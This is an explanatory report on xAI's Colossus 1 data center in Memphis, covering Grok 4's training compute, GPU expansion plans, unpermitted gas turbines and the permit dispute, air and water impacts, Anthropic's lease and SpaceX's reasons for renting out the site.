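Grok 4 followed on 9 July 2025, and the extra computation went into reinforcement learning. According to xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company ran that stage "at pretraining scale" on Colossus, "our 200,000 GPU cluster". It also extended the training material from mathematics and code to many other subjects with checkable answers, and made the training six times as efficient through new software and algorithms. The 30,000 GB200s appear in Epoch's timeline on 22 July, though they may have been on site by June. They probably contributed little to Grok 4's training, since xAI's announcement mentions only 200,000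 GPUs.

Accounts differ on how much computation this took. According to R&D World, Musk said at the launch that Grok 4 had "100 times more training than Grok 2", with a tenfold increase from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and another to Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 17 times its estimate for Grok 2 and less than 10% above its estimate for Grok 3.

If Musk's number refers to raw computation, this machine could not have reached it. A hundred times Grok 2's total would be 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 1.3 billion GPU-hours at the rate that Grok 3's figures imply. Between 17 February and 9 July 2025, 200,000 GPUs could have supplied at most 680 million GPU-hours, and adding Grok 3's 200 million brings the total to only 880 million. In a passage about reinforcement learning in its announcement, xAI made a smaller claim, that this run used over ten times more computation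 "than had been used previously". Musk may have applied that factor to the whole of training, or counted the sixfold gain in efficiency as extra training.

Epoch's figure seems too low. If reinforcement learning used as much computation as Grok 3's pretraining, and Grok 4 also needed pretraining of about the same size, the total should be nearer 9 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI warns that its own estimates for Grok 4 are very uncertain because xAI's statements are "often vague". A total between 5 and 9 × 10²⁶ seems the most reasonable estimate.

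Epoch also estimated the energy used in training, starting from 246 million H100-hours, equivalent to 200,000 GPUs running for 51 days. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch multiplied this by 2.03 to include other computing equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and electrical losses, and by 0.75 because the chips seldom draw their maximum. This gives about 1.3 kilowatts per GPU and 310 gigawatt-hours in total. At rental prices of around $2 per GPU-hour, the run was worth about $490 million, less than 5 percent of Epoch's estimate of what the cluster had cost to build.

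At its release, Grok 4 led several of the hardest tests. One was Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions from more than 100 academic fields. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports that Grok 4 scored 25.4 percent unaided and 38.6 percent with tools such as web search, and that Grok 4 Heavy, a version in which several copies of the model work on a problem together, scored 44.4 percent. xAI advertised 50.7 percent for Grok 4 Heavy, but that score was for the text-only questions. On ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, Grok 4 scored 15.9 percent, nearly double the 8.6 percent of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Scientific American also mentions early criticism of Grok 4's coding and of how easily users could get around its safeguards.

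xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba credited the 200,000 GPUs with allowing ten times as much reinforcement learning as any rival had done. Rivals did not publish such figures, so nobody outside could check this. The machine clearly helped, since Grok 2 had been well behind the leaders a year before, but xAI also changed its data and algorithms, and the test scores cannot separate the effects.

Less is known about which models Colossus 1 served to users. In July 2025 Musk still described all 230,000 GPUs as "operational for training Grok". A year later, SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a version of its prospectus, defined an AI training cluster more broadly, as a system for "training and running advanced AI models". Some of the chips may therefore have begun to serve Grok in between. The next flagship model, Grok 5, did not depend on the site. SpaceX told investors in May 2026 that it was "currently being trained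 at COLOSSUS II" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### The goal of one million GPUs

xAI planned to expand Colossus well beyond 230,000 GPUs. By May 2025 it had announced plans for more than a million (BigDATAwire, 2025), and it still advertises "a roadmap to 1M GPUs" on its web page. Neither source specifies which building would house them. When xAI first announced the goal, there was only one Colossus, so readers naturally took it to mean the former Electrolux factory.

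xAI reached 230,000 chips at the Colossus 1 site, 23 percent of a million. A million Hopper chips would need about 1,400 megawatts of IT power, four times what the site has, and a million GB200s would need about 2,100 megawatts. The property had room to expand, but xAI was still trying to secure electricity for the chips already there.

Later growth took place at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing there to 28 February 2025, 11 days after xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs at Colossus 1. The first 110,000 GB200s came online in October 2025. They provided 278,000 H100-equivalents from 239 megawatts, matching all of Colossus 1 with fewer than half as many chips and 70 percent of the power. SpaceX added 110,000 GB300s, an improved Blackwell system, by April 2026 and at least 220,000 more by June. Epoch then estimated that Colossus 2 had 1.1 million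 H100-equivalents, used 946 megawatts and cost $35.8 billion.

The company has reached a million GPUs if they are counted in H100-equivalents. The two sites together passed that mark in June 2026, with a total of about 1.39 million. Epoch's figures come to only about 670,000 actual chips.

Musk gave a higher count in September 2026. He said that Colossus 2 was running 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, and that SpaceX would add 660,000 GB300s in three equal batches by the end of December, according to *上线66万英伟达Blackwell GPU* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. With the 230,000 at Colossus 1, this would make 1.44 million, the total given in Morales's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (2026). The first batch, due that weekend, would have brought the combined number to one million.

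Epoch AI had not confirmed that growth by early November, when its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. At the site's average of roughly 2.15 kilowatts per chip, Musk's 550,000 GPUs would already need almost 1,200 megawatts. Some of the new chips may be in the building without enough power to run, since Morales reports that SpaceX is building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring the systems fully online. If Musk carries out his whole plan, Colossus 1 will have 16 percent of the company's GPUs and, because its chips are older, a smaller share of the computing speed.

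## Electricity, air pollution and water at the site, 2024 to 2026

Colossus 1 ran on gas turbines for most of its first year because the Memphis grid could not deliver the power xAI needed. xAI wanted 150 megawatts, but the old substation could supply only 8 at first and at most 50 after its upgrade. The turbines burned natural gas to drive generators, and xAI could supply them from the site's gas main.

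The first turbines arrived almost at once. A satellite image from 12 June 2024, a week after the public announcement, shows 16 of them, according to *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned compilation of documents from the later permit dispute. The following table sets the number of turbines beside the grid supply and Epoch AI's estimates of what the computers could draw:

| Date | Grid supply | Turbines on site | IT power |
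|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2024 | 8 MW | 16 | none yet |
| 24 November 2024 | 8 to 50 MW | 27 | 139 MW |
| 26 February 2025 | 8 to 50 MW | 34 | 278 MW |
| 9 April 2025 | 8 to 50 MW | 35 | 278 MW |
| 1 July 2025 | 150 MW | 26 | 278 MW |
| 11 February 2026 | 150 MW plus a third substation | at most 15 | 340 MW |

The early turbines were more powerful than visitors' counts suggested. On 26 August 2024 the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC) wrote to the county health department. Its *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024) lists at least 14 small turbines, reportedly of 2.5 megawatts each, and four of 16 megawatts, totalling about 100 megawatts. The compilation identifies the small turbines as a 5.2-megawatt model, which would raise the total to about 137 megawatts. Including grid power, xAI would have had between 108 and 187 megawatts when Musk announced the finished cluster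 on 2 September. Visitors' counts and the household estimate had implied 53 to 125 megawatts. At the upper end, the supply could have run all 100,000 GPUs with some cooling.

By April 2025 the 35 turbines had a combined capacity of 421 megawatts, comparable to an entire power plant, according to TIME's *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*. Mayor Paul Young said they were a backup source and that only 15 were in use. Thermal images from later that month showed heat coming off 33 of them. The power figures are also inconsistent with the mayor's account, since the grid could supply at most 50 megawatts until 1 May and the computers alone could draw 278 megawatts.

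The second substation brought the grid supply to 150 megawatts on 1 May 2025. xAI had already asked for another 150 megawatts. In January 2025, MLGW's chief executive, Doug McGowen, called it "uncertain" when or if that load would come online (Fortune, 2025). The third substation, in place by February 2026, presumably supplies the additional 150 megawatts.

### What powers the site now

Colossus 1 now seems to run mainly on grid power, supplemented by gas turbines and batteries. If the third substation delivers everything xAI asked for, the grid can supply 300 megawatts. The Shelby County Health Department's *Public Notice* (2026) of 7 April lists 12 permanent turbines. Particle News reports a limit of 247 megawatts for the 15 turbines the county originally permitted, so 12 would provide up to about 198 megawatts.

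The Greater Memphis Chamber calls these turbines a "secondary emergency backup". Using them only as backup would not be enough at full load, because the computing equipment alone would need 340 megawatts and the grid can supply 300. But chips seldom draw their maximum power. At three-quarters of the maximum, the factor Epoch used for Grok 4's training, the computers would need 255 megawatts, and the grid could supply them and some of the cooling. The turbines therefore probably run at busy times as well as during outages. According to the compilation, xAI has published no environmental disclosure for the site, so how often they run is unknown.

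Data Center Dynamics reported in May 2025 that xAI had installed 168 Tesla Megapacks. These batteries smooth swings in demand but do not generate electricity.

According to a CNBC film summarised in Owen (2026), *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35*, the data center's load was not smoothed enough and was "blowing out" the turbines, and xAI gave up a plan to run the site off the grid. The swings in load that Musk described in 2024 make the damage plausible, but the off-grid plan is harder to believe because xAI was asking MLGW for 150 megawatts before it had any chips in the building.

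Epoch AI also noticed solar panels beside the building in June 2026, but gives no capacity for them.

### Did the temporary turbines need a permit?

Under the federal Clean Air Act, a company normally needs a permit before it installs a large stationary source of pollution. "Nonroad engines", a category meant for movable machinery, are exempt. The Shelby County Health Department, which enforces the act in Memphis, treated xAI's trailer-mounted turbines as exempt. It regulated gas generators only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days, Michigan Public reported in 2024. The department also told TIME that temporary turbines were the responsibility of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA said in July 2025 that it was reviewing concerns about the turbines with the department.

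The SELC disputed this on the wording of the law. The compilation sets out its argument in three steps:

- The act defines a nonroad engine as one that is not subject to the EPA's performance standards for new stationary sources.
- Those standards cover every turbine that burns fuel at a rate above 10 million British thermal units an hour, and the smallest turbine in Memphis burned 60 million.
- A turbine on a trailer still counts as stationary, because the EPA's definition allows it to be "mounted on a vehicle for portability".

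If this is right, none of the 35 turbines could have been a nonroad engine, and the 364 days were irrelevant. The department relied on what the EPA had told it. Its lawyer later said the EPA had confirmed in several discussions that temporary turbines did not need permits. The SELC's reading fits the definitions better, but a regulator that follows informal federal advice is not obviously acting in bad faith.

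xAI applied for a permit in January 2025, for 15 permanent turbines only. Hundreds of people came to the county's hearing on 25 April, and every commenter opposed the application, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. On 17 June the SELC sent xAI a notice on behalf of the NAACP, a national civil rights organisation, that it intended to sue. Anyone who wants to enforce the Clean Air Act in this way must give 60 days' warning.

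The NAACP never filed that lawsuit. xAI removed its unpermitted turbines after the notice. The NAACP's April 2026 suit concerns turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that serve Colossus 2. Some press reports mention a lawsuit over the Memphis turbines, but only the notice existed when WREG mentioned one in July 2025.

### The July 2025 permit and the appeal

The health department approved the 15 turbines on 2 July 2025. The permit went to CTC Property LLC, an xAI affiliate, and runs through 2027. It limits emissions of nitrogen oxides, the main pollutants in the dispute, over a rolling 12 months. The department estimated the turbines' potential emissions at 87.14 tons a year. xAI must also keep monitoring records for five years, report twice a year and stay within a limit on start-ups and shutdowns.

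xAI has no hourly limit to meet and does not have to measure nitrogen oxides continuously. According to the compilation, the county's draft permit for comparable turbines at the Tennessee Valley Authority's nearby Allen plant required both continuous measurement and three-hour limits. The difference matters for neighbours because a yearly total reveals little about short periods of high pollution.

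The NAACP and Young, Gifted & Green, a Memphis environmental group, appealed to the county's Air Pollution Control Board on 16 July. They objected to the exemption for temporary turbines, which the appeal said would let companies "install and operate any number of new polluting turbines at any time" (Tennessee Lookout, 2025). They also argued that the department had assessed the permit as if the site were empty. They counted 22 unpermitted turbines running on 2 July, at least 11 of which were not among the 15 in the permit. Those 11 alone could emit 560 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, more than twice the 250 tons at which a site becomes a "major source" and needs a stricter review.

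xAI called the appeal "baseless" and "politically driven". It told WREG that it had already decommissioned all the temporary turbines and that its permanent ones would make the site the lowest-emitting of its type in the country. The statement about the temporary turbines came two weeks after the permit, so it does not necessarily contradict the appellants' count. It also doesn't answer their legal point, which concerned the equipment on site when the county made its decision.

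The board dismissed the appeal by six votes to one on 15 December 2025, after a seven-hour hearing. The Tri-State Defender reported that xAI's lawyer called the law on temporary turbines "clear as mud" and that the removal of the turbines weighed in the company's favour. The newspaper describes the vote as approval of the permit, while the SELC describes it as a dismissal for mootness, meaning that the dispute no longer had any practical effect. The permit stayed in force, and the board did not decide whether the 35 turbines had been legal. An SELC lawyer told the Memphis Flyer that the decision left "an unlawful policy" in place.

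The latest step on record is the public notice of April 2026. CTC Property asked to turn the construction permit into an operating permit and to cut the number of turbines from 15 to 12. The department wrote that it intended to approve the request, subject to 30 days of public comment.

### What the EPA's 2026 rule changed

On 9 January 2026, 25 days after the board's vote, the EPA signed *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), a rule that creates a separate subcategory for turbines in temporary use. The rule therefore treats them as stationary sources, which supports what the SELC had argued since 2024. The SELC says the rule confirms that even portable turbines need permits.

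*EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026), by Clark Hill, a law firm that represents industry, concludes that the rule "significantly reduces permit obligations" for some turbines at data centers. It also predicts that the EPA will define a further category of "mobile source turbine". Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa* (2026) says the limits are much less strict than those the EPA proposed in 2024. The rule both brings temporary turbines under the standards and makes the standards easier to meet.

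The rule is in force, and EPA has since corrected technical and typographical errors in it. It covers turbines built or modified after 13 December 2024, so it probably doesn't apply to most of the Memphis turbines, which were on site by November 2024. Those turbines would fall under the older standards, and no court has ruled on how those standards applied at Colossus 1.

On 30 October 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the NAACP's Southaven case and rejected xAI's argument that its turbines were exempt mobile sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. The decision does not bind courts in Tennessee, but it makes the county's 2024 position look weaker.

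### What residents objected to

The nearest neighbourhood is Boxtown, about two and a half miles east of the site. It is a predominantly Black community founded by formerly enslaved people, with a median income of $37,000. A refinery, a steel mill and a gas power plant already operate in the area, and a 2013 study put the cancer rate in southwest Memphis at four times the national average. Wittenberg (2025) reports in *‘How come I can’t breathe?’* that the area already led Tennessee in emergency visits for asthma.

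Residents described a smell of gas and new breathing problems. Alexis Humphreys, 28, told TIME that in July 2025 she had her first severe asthma attack in 15 years. Easter Knox, 76, said she had stopped opening her windows. These accounts explain the anger at the hearings, but individual cases cannot show whether the turbines, the older plants or the summer heat caused the breathing problems.

In August 2025 the city council reserved a quarter of xAI's property tax to compensate the neighbourhoods closest to its data centers. With tax revenue projected at $25 million or more a year, their share would be at least $6 million a year. Justin Pearson, who represents Boxtown in the state legislature, likened the plan to a bribe.

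The Greater Memphis Chamber also defended the company. It sent mailers to residents in at least two neighbourhoods, promising to "prioritize compliance with existing standards", ProPublica reported. Bobby White, a chamber executive, told TIME there was no evidence that xAI had done anything unlawful. By then, xAI had become the chamber's biggest funder.

### Potential emissions

The SELC used manufacturers' data to estimate the nitrogen oxides that the 35 turbines could release in a year if they ran at full power throughout. The most often quoted range is 1,200 to 2,000 tons, while the SELC's appeal gives 1,000 to 2,100 tons. TIME notes that this would exceed the emissions of Memphis airport. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog.

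Nobody measured that amount. In autumn 2024 the whole site would have needed at most about 195 megawatts, less than half of what the 35 turbines could produce. Use was heavier in the spring of 2025, but all 35 turbines were on site for only a few months. Actual emissions in the first year were therefore probably well below 2,000 tons, but they may still have been several hundred tons because the turbines apparently had no pollution controls.

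With pollution controls, the 15 permitted turbines could emit 0.35 tons a year per megawatt of capacity, compared with 2.9 to 4.8 tons for the 35 temporary ones. The temporary turbines could therefore emit 8 to 13 times as much per megawatt, if the permitted ones perform as described in the permit application. At the permitted turbines' rate, 12 turbines would emit at most about 70 tons a year.

### What the air measurements found

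The strongest evidence of an effect comes from satellites. At TIME's request, Joshua Fu and Zhixu Sun of the University of Tennessee used NASA and European Space Agency data to compare nitrogen dioxide levels over South Memphis before and after June 2024, correcting for the weather. The average rose by 3 percent. Peak levels rose by 79 percent right around the data center and by 9 percent in Boxtown.

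The researchers consider the peaks more relevant to health because high concentrations do more harm. But a maximum depends on a few extreme readings, and satellites measure the gas in the column of air above a place, where levels may differ from those people breathe on the ground. Fu and Sun also wrote that the changes probably reflect both xAI and heavier use of the Allen power plant. Their results suggest that pollution near the site got worse at times, but do not show how much of it came from the turbines.

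Researchers at the University of Memphis found almost no effect. In The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, they describe three pieces of evidence:

- They put the company's figures for 11 pollutants into a computer model that the EPA recommends. Fine particles, known as PM2.5, rose by about 1 percent, and nitrogen dioxide stayed well below the national standard.
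- They compared satellite data on fine particles from before and after 1 September 2024 and found no significant change.
- An accredited laboratory measured the air in Boxtown for two days in June 2025, and its results were close to the model's predictions.

The model's result depends on the accuracy of xAI's figures. Chunrong Jia, the professor who presented it in spring 2025, acknowledged "huge uncertainty" for this reason, and The Daily Memphian included the condition in its headline, *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality if company’s claims are*. xAI had then disclosed 15 turbines, but 34 or 35 were on site. If the model used emissions for 15 turbines with controls, it would have understated the pollution considerably. The satellite comparison does not depend on xAI's figures, but it used fine particles, which are a poor measure of pollution from turbines that mainly emit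 nitrogen oxides.

The laboratory tests probably took place on 13 and 16 June, the dates MLK50 gives for tests commissioned by the City of Memphis. The city reported no dangerous pollution levels in Boxtown, Whitehaven or Downtown. Critics told TIME that three locations and two 12-hour periods were too few, that some monitors were underneath buildings, and that nobody had measured ozone. xAI had begun removing turbines in May, before the tests. The results are fair evidence that the air was acceptable on those days, but weak evidence about the previous winter.

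At the December hearing, xAI's lawyers cited a government website to argue that air quality had improved since the turbines arrived. But the website could not have shown local changes, because South Memphis had been without a government air monitor for more than a decade.

Residents then set up their own sensors. *Community air monitoring project finds South Memphis is regularly exposed to unsafe* (Stephenson, 2026) reports that from 11 November 2025 to 11 March 2026, average fine-particle levels at three sites exceeded the EPA's annual standard of 9 micrograms per cubic metre at all times of day. In the Westwood and Whitehaven area, the average was above 15. The county objected that the low-cost sensors do not meet federal requirements. The researchers had tested them beside official monitors for a month, which makes the results more credible, but the results cover only four winter months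 and the standard is for a full year. By then the temporary turbines had gone, and the report does not attribute the particles to xAI, so it is stronger evidence that the area has a pollution problem than that Colossus 1 caused it.

Ozone remains the largest gap in these studies. Four of the five government monitors in greater Memphis recorded ozone above the federal standard between 2022 and 2024, mostly before xAI arrived. Nitrogen oxides from the turbines would have added to the ozone, possibly some distance downwind, but none of the studies estimates by how much.

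The effect on health is also unmeasured. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, writes that "credible reports" link the site to more hospital admissions, but the studies above measured or modelled air pollution and did not examine hospital records. Austin Dalgo, a doctor in South Memphis, told TIME that he would not be surprised if nitrogen oxides from the turbines had worsened some of his patients' symptoms. His suspicion is reasonable because nitrogen dioxide aggravates asthma, but it doesn't show how many people were affected.

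### Cooling water and the delayed recycling plant

Colossus 1 cools its chips with drinking water, which MLGW pumps from the Memphis Sand Aquifer beneath the city. The group Protect Our Aquifer documented use of 1.3 million gallons a day and expected it to approach 5 million, according to the compilation. The switch from chillers to cooling towers probably increased water use.

xAI had promised a substitute. It would spend $80 million on a plant to clean wastewater from the municipal treatment works nearby and use that for cooling. The plant was not in xAI's first plans and came about because the city asked for one. It would process up to 13 million gallons a day, ten times the documented use of Colossus 1. Most of the benefit would therefore come from other customers. The Tennessee Valley Authority and Nucor Steel have agreed to switch from the aquifer to recycled water.

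The compilation dates the water recycling plant's groundbreaking to August 2025, and Wastewater Digest dates it to October. On 8 April 2026 the project's engineer announced "an indefinite pause", according to 512 Pixels' *xAI’s Memphis Water Treatment Plant ‘on an Indefinite Pause’*. xAI said it was giving priority to "other more immediate projects" and that its plans had not changed, ConstructConnect reports. Musk wrote that the company first had to finish Colossus 2 and make it "extremely stable". Without the plant, the site still depends on drinking water, Hardiman notes in *Elon Musk gives timeline on water recycling plant*.

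After a meeting with the mayor, xAI committed to resuming construction by the first quarter of 2027. It will need new designers because the original engineering team has left. Sarah Houston of Protect Our Aquifer welcomed the commitment but asked for enforceable deadlines. Her request is reasonable, since the company stopped work within months of starting and the new date covers only the restart. The pause came just after xAI switched to a cooling system that uses more water.

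### What changed when Anthropic became the user

Anthropic's arrival in May 2026 did not visibly change the power supply, cooling or permits. SpaceX's affiliate still holds the air permit, and SpaceX is still responsible for the water plant.

The deal could increase pollution and water use if Anthropic keeps the chips busier than SpaceX would have, because busy chips need more electricity and cooling than idle ones. The turbines would run more, and the cooling towers would evaporate more water. The effect would be small if Grok would have kept the site equally busy.

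Criticism began on the day of the announcement. In *Anthropic moves into Musk’s Memphis data center*, Wittenberg (2026) recalled the unpermitted turbines and the delayed water plant. Willison called the choice of site "a really bad look". He also quoted Andy Masley, who wrote, "I would simply not run my computing out of this specific data center." Masley usually argues that people exaggerate the environmental harm of data centers, especially their water use.

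The temporary turbines had been gone for about ten months when Anthropic signed the lease, so its computing did not cause their emissions. The more serious objection is that Anthropic pays a supplier that gained time by running the turbines without permits and still owes Memphis a water plant. Anthropic also benefits from the time saved, because it needed capacity quickly and the site was ready.

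Anthropic's statements about energy cover the whole company. It says it is working to "broaden our energy mix with geothermal, wind, solar, and emerging technologies", as quoted in the Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026). That advocacy group found commitments to renewable power only in Norway and Canada. It estimates that in 2028 gas will supply 87 percent of the power for Anthropic's US data centers and coal 11 percent. The estimate is based on the plants most likely to increase their output to meet new demand. Averaging all plants on the grid, including nuclear and renewable ones, would give a lower fossil fuel share.

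Anthropic is a customer and does not run the site, so it can't replace the turbines or lay water pipes. *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAI’s First Memphis Data Center*, a 512 Pixels post by a Memphis writer, argues that even if Anthropic owned the site, the only meaningful thing it could do for the local environment would be to restart the water plant project. The post says the site is unlikely to get a cleaner source of energy soon, whichever chatbot it runs.

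Anthropic takes all of the capacity, which may give it influence over how the site is run. It could ask SpaceX to agree to a contractual deadline for the plant, or to publish the turbines' running hours and emissions. Without SpaceX's consent, it could also move work for Claude's users to other data centers, reducing the load in Memphis on hot afternoons, when the grid is short of power and ozone forms fastest.

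## Why SpaceX had the site to spare, February to May 2026

When SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, it gained two data centers in Memphis that could each train a leading AI model. xAI had trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 on Colossus 1. The newer Colossus 2 already matched it in computing speed and was twice as fast by April. SpaceX moved Grok's training to Colossus 2 and rented out Colossus 1 in May. Accounts differ on whether SpaceX no longer needed the older site, could not make it work with the newer one, or mainly wanted the income.

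### The move to Colossus 2

Ontiveros and colleagues date the start of Colossus 2 to 7 March 2025, when xAI bought a million-square-foot warehouse in Memphis and two adjacent plots. As at Colossus 1, xAI saved time by starting with an existing building. It also bought a former Duke Energy power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and installed gas turbines there. By 22 August the warehouse had 119 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of computers. By the same analysts' count, xAI reached this stage in six months, while Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took 15.

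SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a shorter time, 91 days, for the first cluster at Colossus 2. The count cannot start with the purchase of the warehouse, because 91 days from then would be 6 June, and the first sign of racks in the building dates from July.

By early April 2026, Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s and 110,000 GB300s. Epoch AI estimates their combined speed at 556,000 H100-equivalents and their IT power at 490 megawatts. Colossus 1 then provided about a third of the two sites' combined computing speed. Epoch rates the two types of Blackwell chip as equally fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so Colossus 2 was close to uniform in chip speed.

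Willison reports that Musk, writing on X, said he had agreed to lease Colossus 1 because "SpaceXAI had already moved training to Colossus 2". Musk gave no date for the move, but it must have come after October 2025, when the first cluster at Colossus 2 came online, and before the deal in May. SpaceX's prospectus lists Grok 5 as already in training at Colossus 2, but elsewhere describes the site's next expansion as designed for that model. The training run may have begun on only part of the planned hardware.

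Colossus 1 may still have been running older Grok models for customers. On the evening before Anthropic's announcement, xAI gave software developers ten days' notice that it would withdraw eight models, including Grok 3 and the original Grok 4. Willison asked whether those models had been running at Colossus 1, which the timing makes plausible but nothing on record confirms.

### SpaceX's AI finances before the stock offering

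SpaceX was spending far more on AI than it earned from it. Its AI segment includes the social network X as well as Grok, so the revenue below includes X's advertising:

| | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | $3.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| AI operating loss | $6.4 billion | $2.5 billion |
| AI capital spending | $12.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Operating profit of the Starlink segment | $4.4 billion | $1.2 billion |

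Starlink's profit did not cover the AI losses in either period. The cash drain was also larger than the losses, because companies deduct the cost of new chips and buildings from their profits over several years. AI capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 was three times that of a year earlier and made up 76 percent of SpaceX's total.

Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in those three months, and that it ended the period owing $29.1 billion. At that rate the remaining cash would have lasted a little over five months. SpaceX could still borrow, and it enlarged its credit line in May, but it needed a large new source of funds to keep building at this pace.

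SpaceX planned to raise the money through a stock offering in June. It published its prospectus on 20 May, two weeks after Anthropic announced the deal. Some reports put the company's expected valuation in the offering at more than $2 trillion, according to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*.

Doubts about how xAI would pay for Colossus 2 predated the merger. In September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues estimated that it would cost tens of billions of dollars and that most of xAI's small revenue consisted of transfers from X, a company in the same group. The merger gave xAI access to SpaceX's cash and credit, but it also added xAI's losses to the accounts that SpaceX was about to show investors.

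### SpaceX's account and Bloomberg's

SpaceX presented the deal to investors as a choice about how to use its computers. It wrote that the contracts allow it to "monetize a portion of the compute capacity" and to take the capacity back for its own projects if necessary. It added that it had enough left to train and run its own models. The first version of the prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), similarly described giving outside customers access to "select compute capacity".

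SpaceX does not describe Colossus 1 as idle in that passage, and it could have had enough computing power without the site while still using it. Commentators use stronger wording. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, for example, describes the deal as "monetizing dormant capacity".

Bloomberg published a less flattering account on 12 June, while SpaceX was presenting its offering to investors. *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Ludlow, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter, who said SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three data center campuses working together. Engineers ran into delays connecting Colossus 1 to two sites more than 10 miles away, and aging network equipment made the delays worse. The mixture of chips at Colossus 1 also complicated the work, since the other campuses used mostly Blackwell. SpaceX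 then decided the building was worth more as a rental.

Ludlow calls the newer campuses Colossus 2 and 3. SpaceX's prospectus has no separate name for a third site and probably counts both as COLOSSUS II.

The sources are unnamed, and SpaceX did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. The sources mentioned "some older accelerators" besides the Hopper and Blackwell chips, but Musk's inventory of the site lists nothing older than the H100. The building may contain a small number of other chips, or a source may have been imprecise. The rest of the account fits the known hardware.

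### Why one slow chip holds up the others

In each round of synchronized training, every chip processes its share of the examples, and the chips then average their results so that they all start the next round with the same model. A straggler, such as a chip that takes twice as long as the rest, therefore delays all the others.

Adding chips can make training slower. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a new chip processes 25 training examples a second, an old chip processes 10, and each round uses 1,000. Exchanging results takes half a second within one site but two seconds between two sites.

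| Chips in the job | Time to calculate | Time to exchange | Length of a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 new chips at one site | 4.0 s | 0.5 s | 4.5 s |
| The same plus 10 old chips elsewhere, equal shares | 5.0 s | 2.0 s | 7.0 s |
| The same 20 chips, shares matched to their speed | 2.9 s | 2.0 s | 4.9 s |

With equal shares, each chip gets 50 examples. The new chips finish in two seconds and then wait three seconds for the old ones. Giving the old chips smaller shares removes the waiting, but the slow link between the sites still cancels the gain. In this example the company would do better to train on the ten new chips and find other work for the old ones.

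The same reasoning applies to the chip counts in Memphis. If SpaceX had trained a model at Colossus 1 alone and given every chip an equal share, the 30,000 Blackwell chips would have run at Hopper speed. The site would then have performed like 230,000 H100s instead of 276,000, a loss of 17 percent. SpaceX could have avoided even that loss by giving the Blackwell chips a separate job.

The loss is much greater when the two sites work together. Colossus 1 and the 220,000 Blackwell chips at Colossus 2 had a combined speed of about 832,000 H100-equivalents in April. If every chip had been given an equal share of the work, all 450,000 would have run at Hopper speed, for a total of 450,000 H100-equivalents, less than the 556,000 Colossus 2 could do on its own. These are theoretical peak speeds, and good software would recover part of the loss, but they help explain why engineers might have preferred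 to leave Colossus 1 out.

Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* relays a similar explanation from Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, but applies it to Colossus 1 alone. It also calls the effect "exponential" at 220,000 chips. That is wrong for a fixed difference in speed, which wastes the same proportion of time in a small cluster as in a large one with the same mix. Random faults do waste a larger share of time as a cluster grows. If each chip had a one in 100,000 chance of stalling in a given round, a cluster of 1,000 chips would lose time in 1 percent of rounds, and one of 230,000 chips in 90 percent.

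The distance between the sites need not be a serious obstacle, because distant sites can exchange results just once a round. At the signal speed in Epoch's example of Texas and New York, 10 miles adds about 0.08 milliseconds each way, some 50 times longer than a signal needs to cross a large building. That delay matters for chips that exchange data thousands of times in a round, but engineers normally keep such chips in the same server or rack.

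The amount of data is the harder problem. Suppose each site holds a copy of a model with 1.7 trillion parameters, the reported size of Grok 4. At two bytes per parameter, the results of one round come to 3.4 terabytes. One 400-gigabit link would need 68 seconds to carry them, and 100 links would need about 0.7 seconds. SpaceX told investors it expected later models to reach several trillion parameters, which would increase the traffic. Joining the sites was possible in principle but required a lot of fast network equipment. Ontiveros and colleagues describe Google as the master of training across several data centers, so the problem can be overcome.

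Inference avoids most of this. In the invented example, suppose a new chip answers 25 questions a minute and an old one answers 10. Together the 20 chips answer 350 a minute, and each old chip adds its full 10 wherever it is. Only users whose questions go to old chips wait a little longer. Chips that work together on one answer must stay synchronized, but the operator can group identical chips together. A company that wants to serve more users can therefore get nearly full value from a site that is awkward to include in a large training run.

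### Where the 11 percent figure comes from

Many articles about the deal mention that xAI used only 11 percent of its computing power. The figure comes from an internal memo from spring 2026 and covers all of xAI's chips, not Colossus 1 alone.

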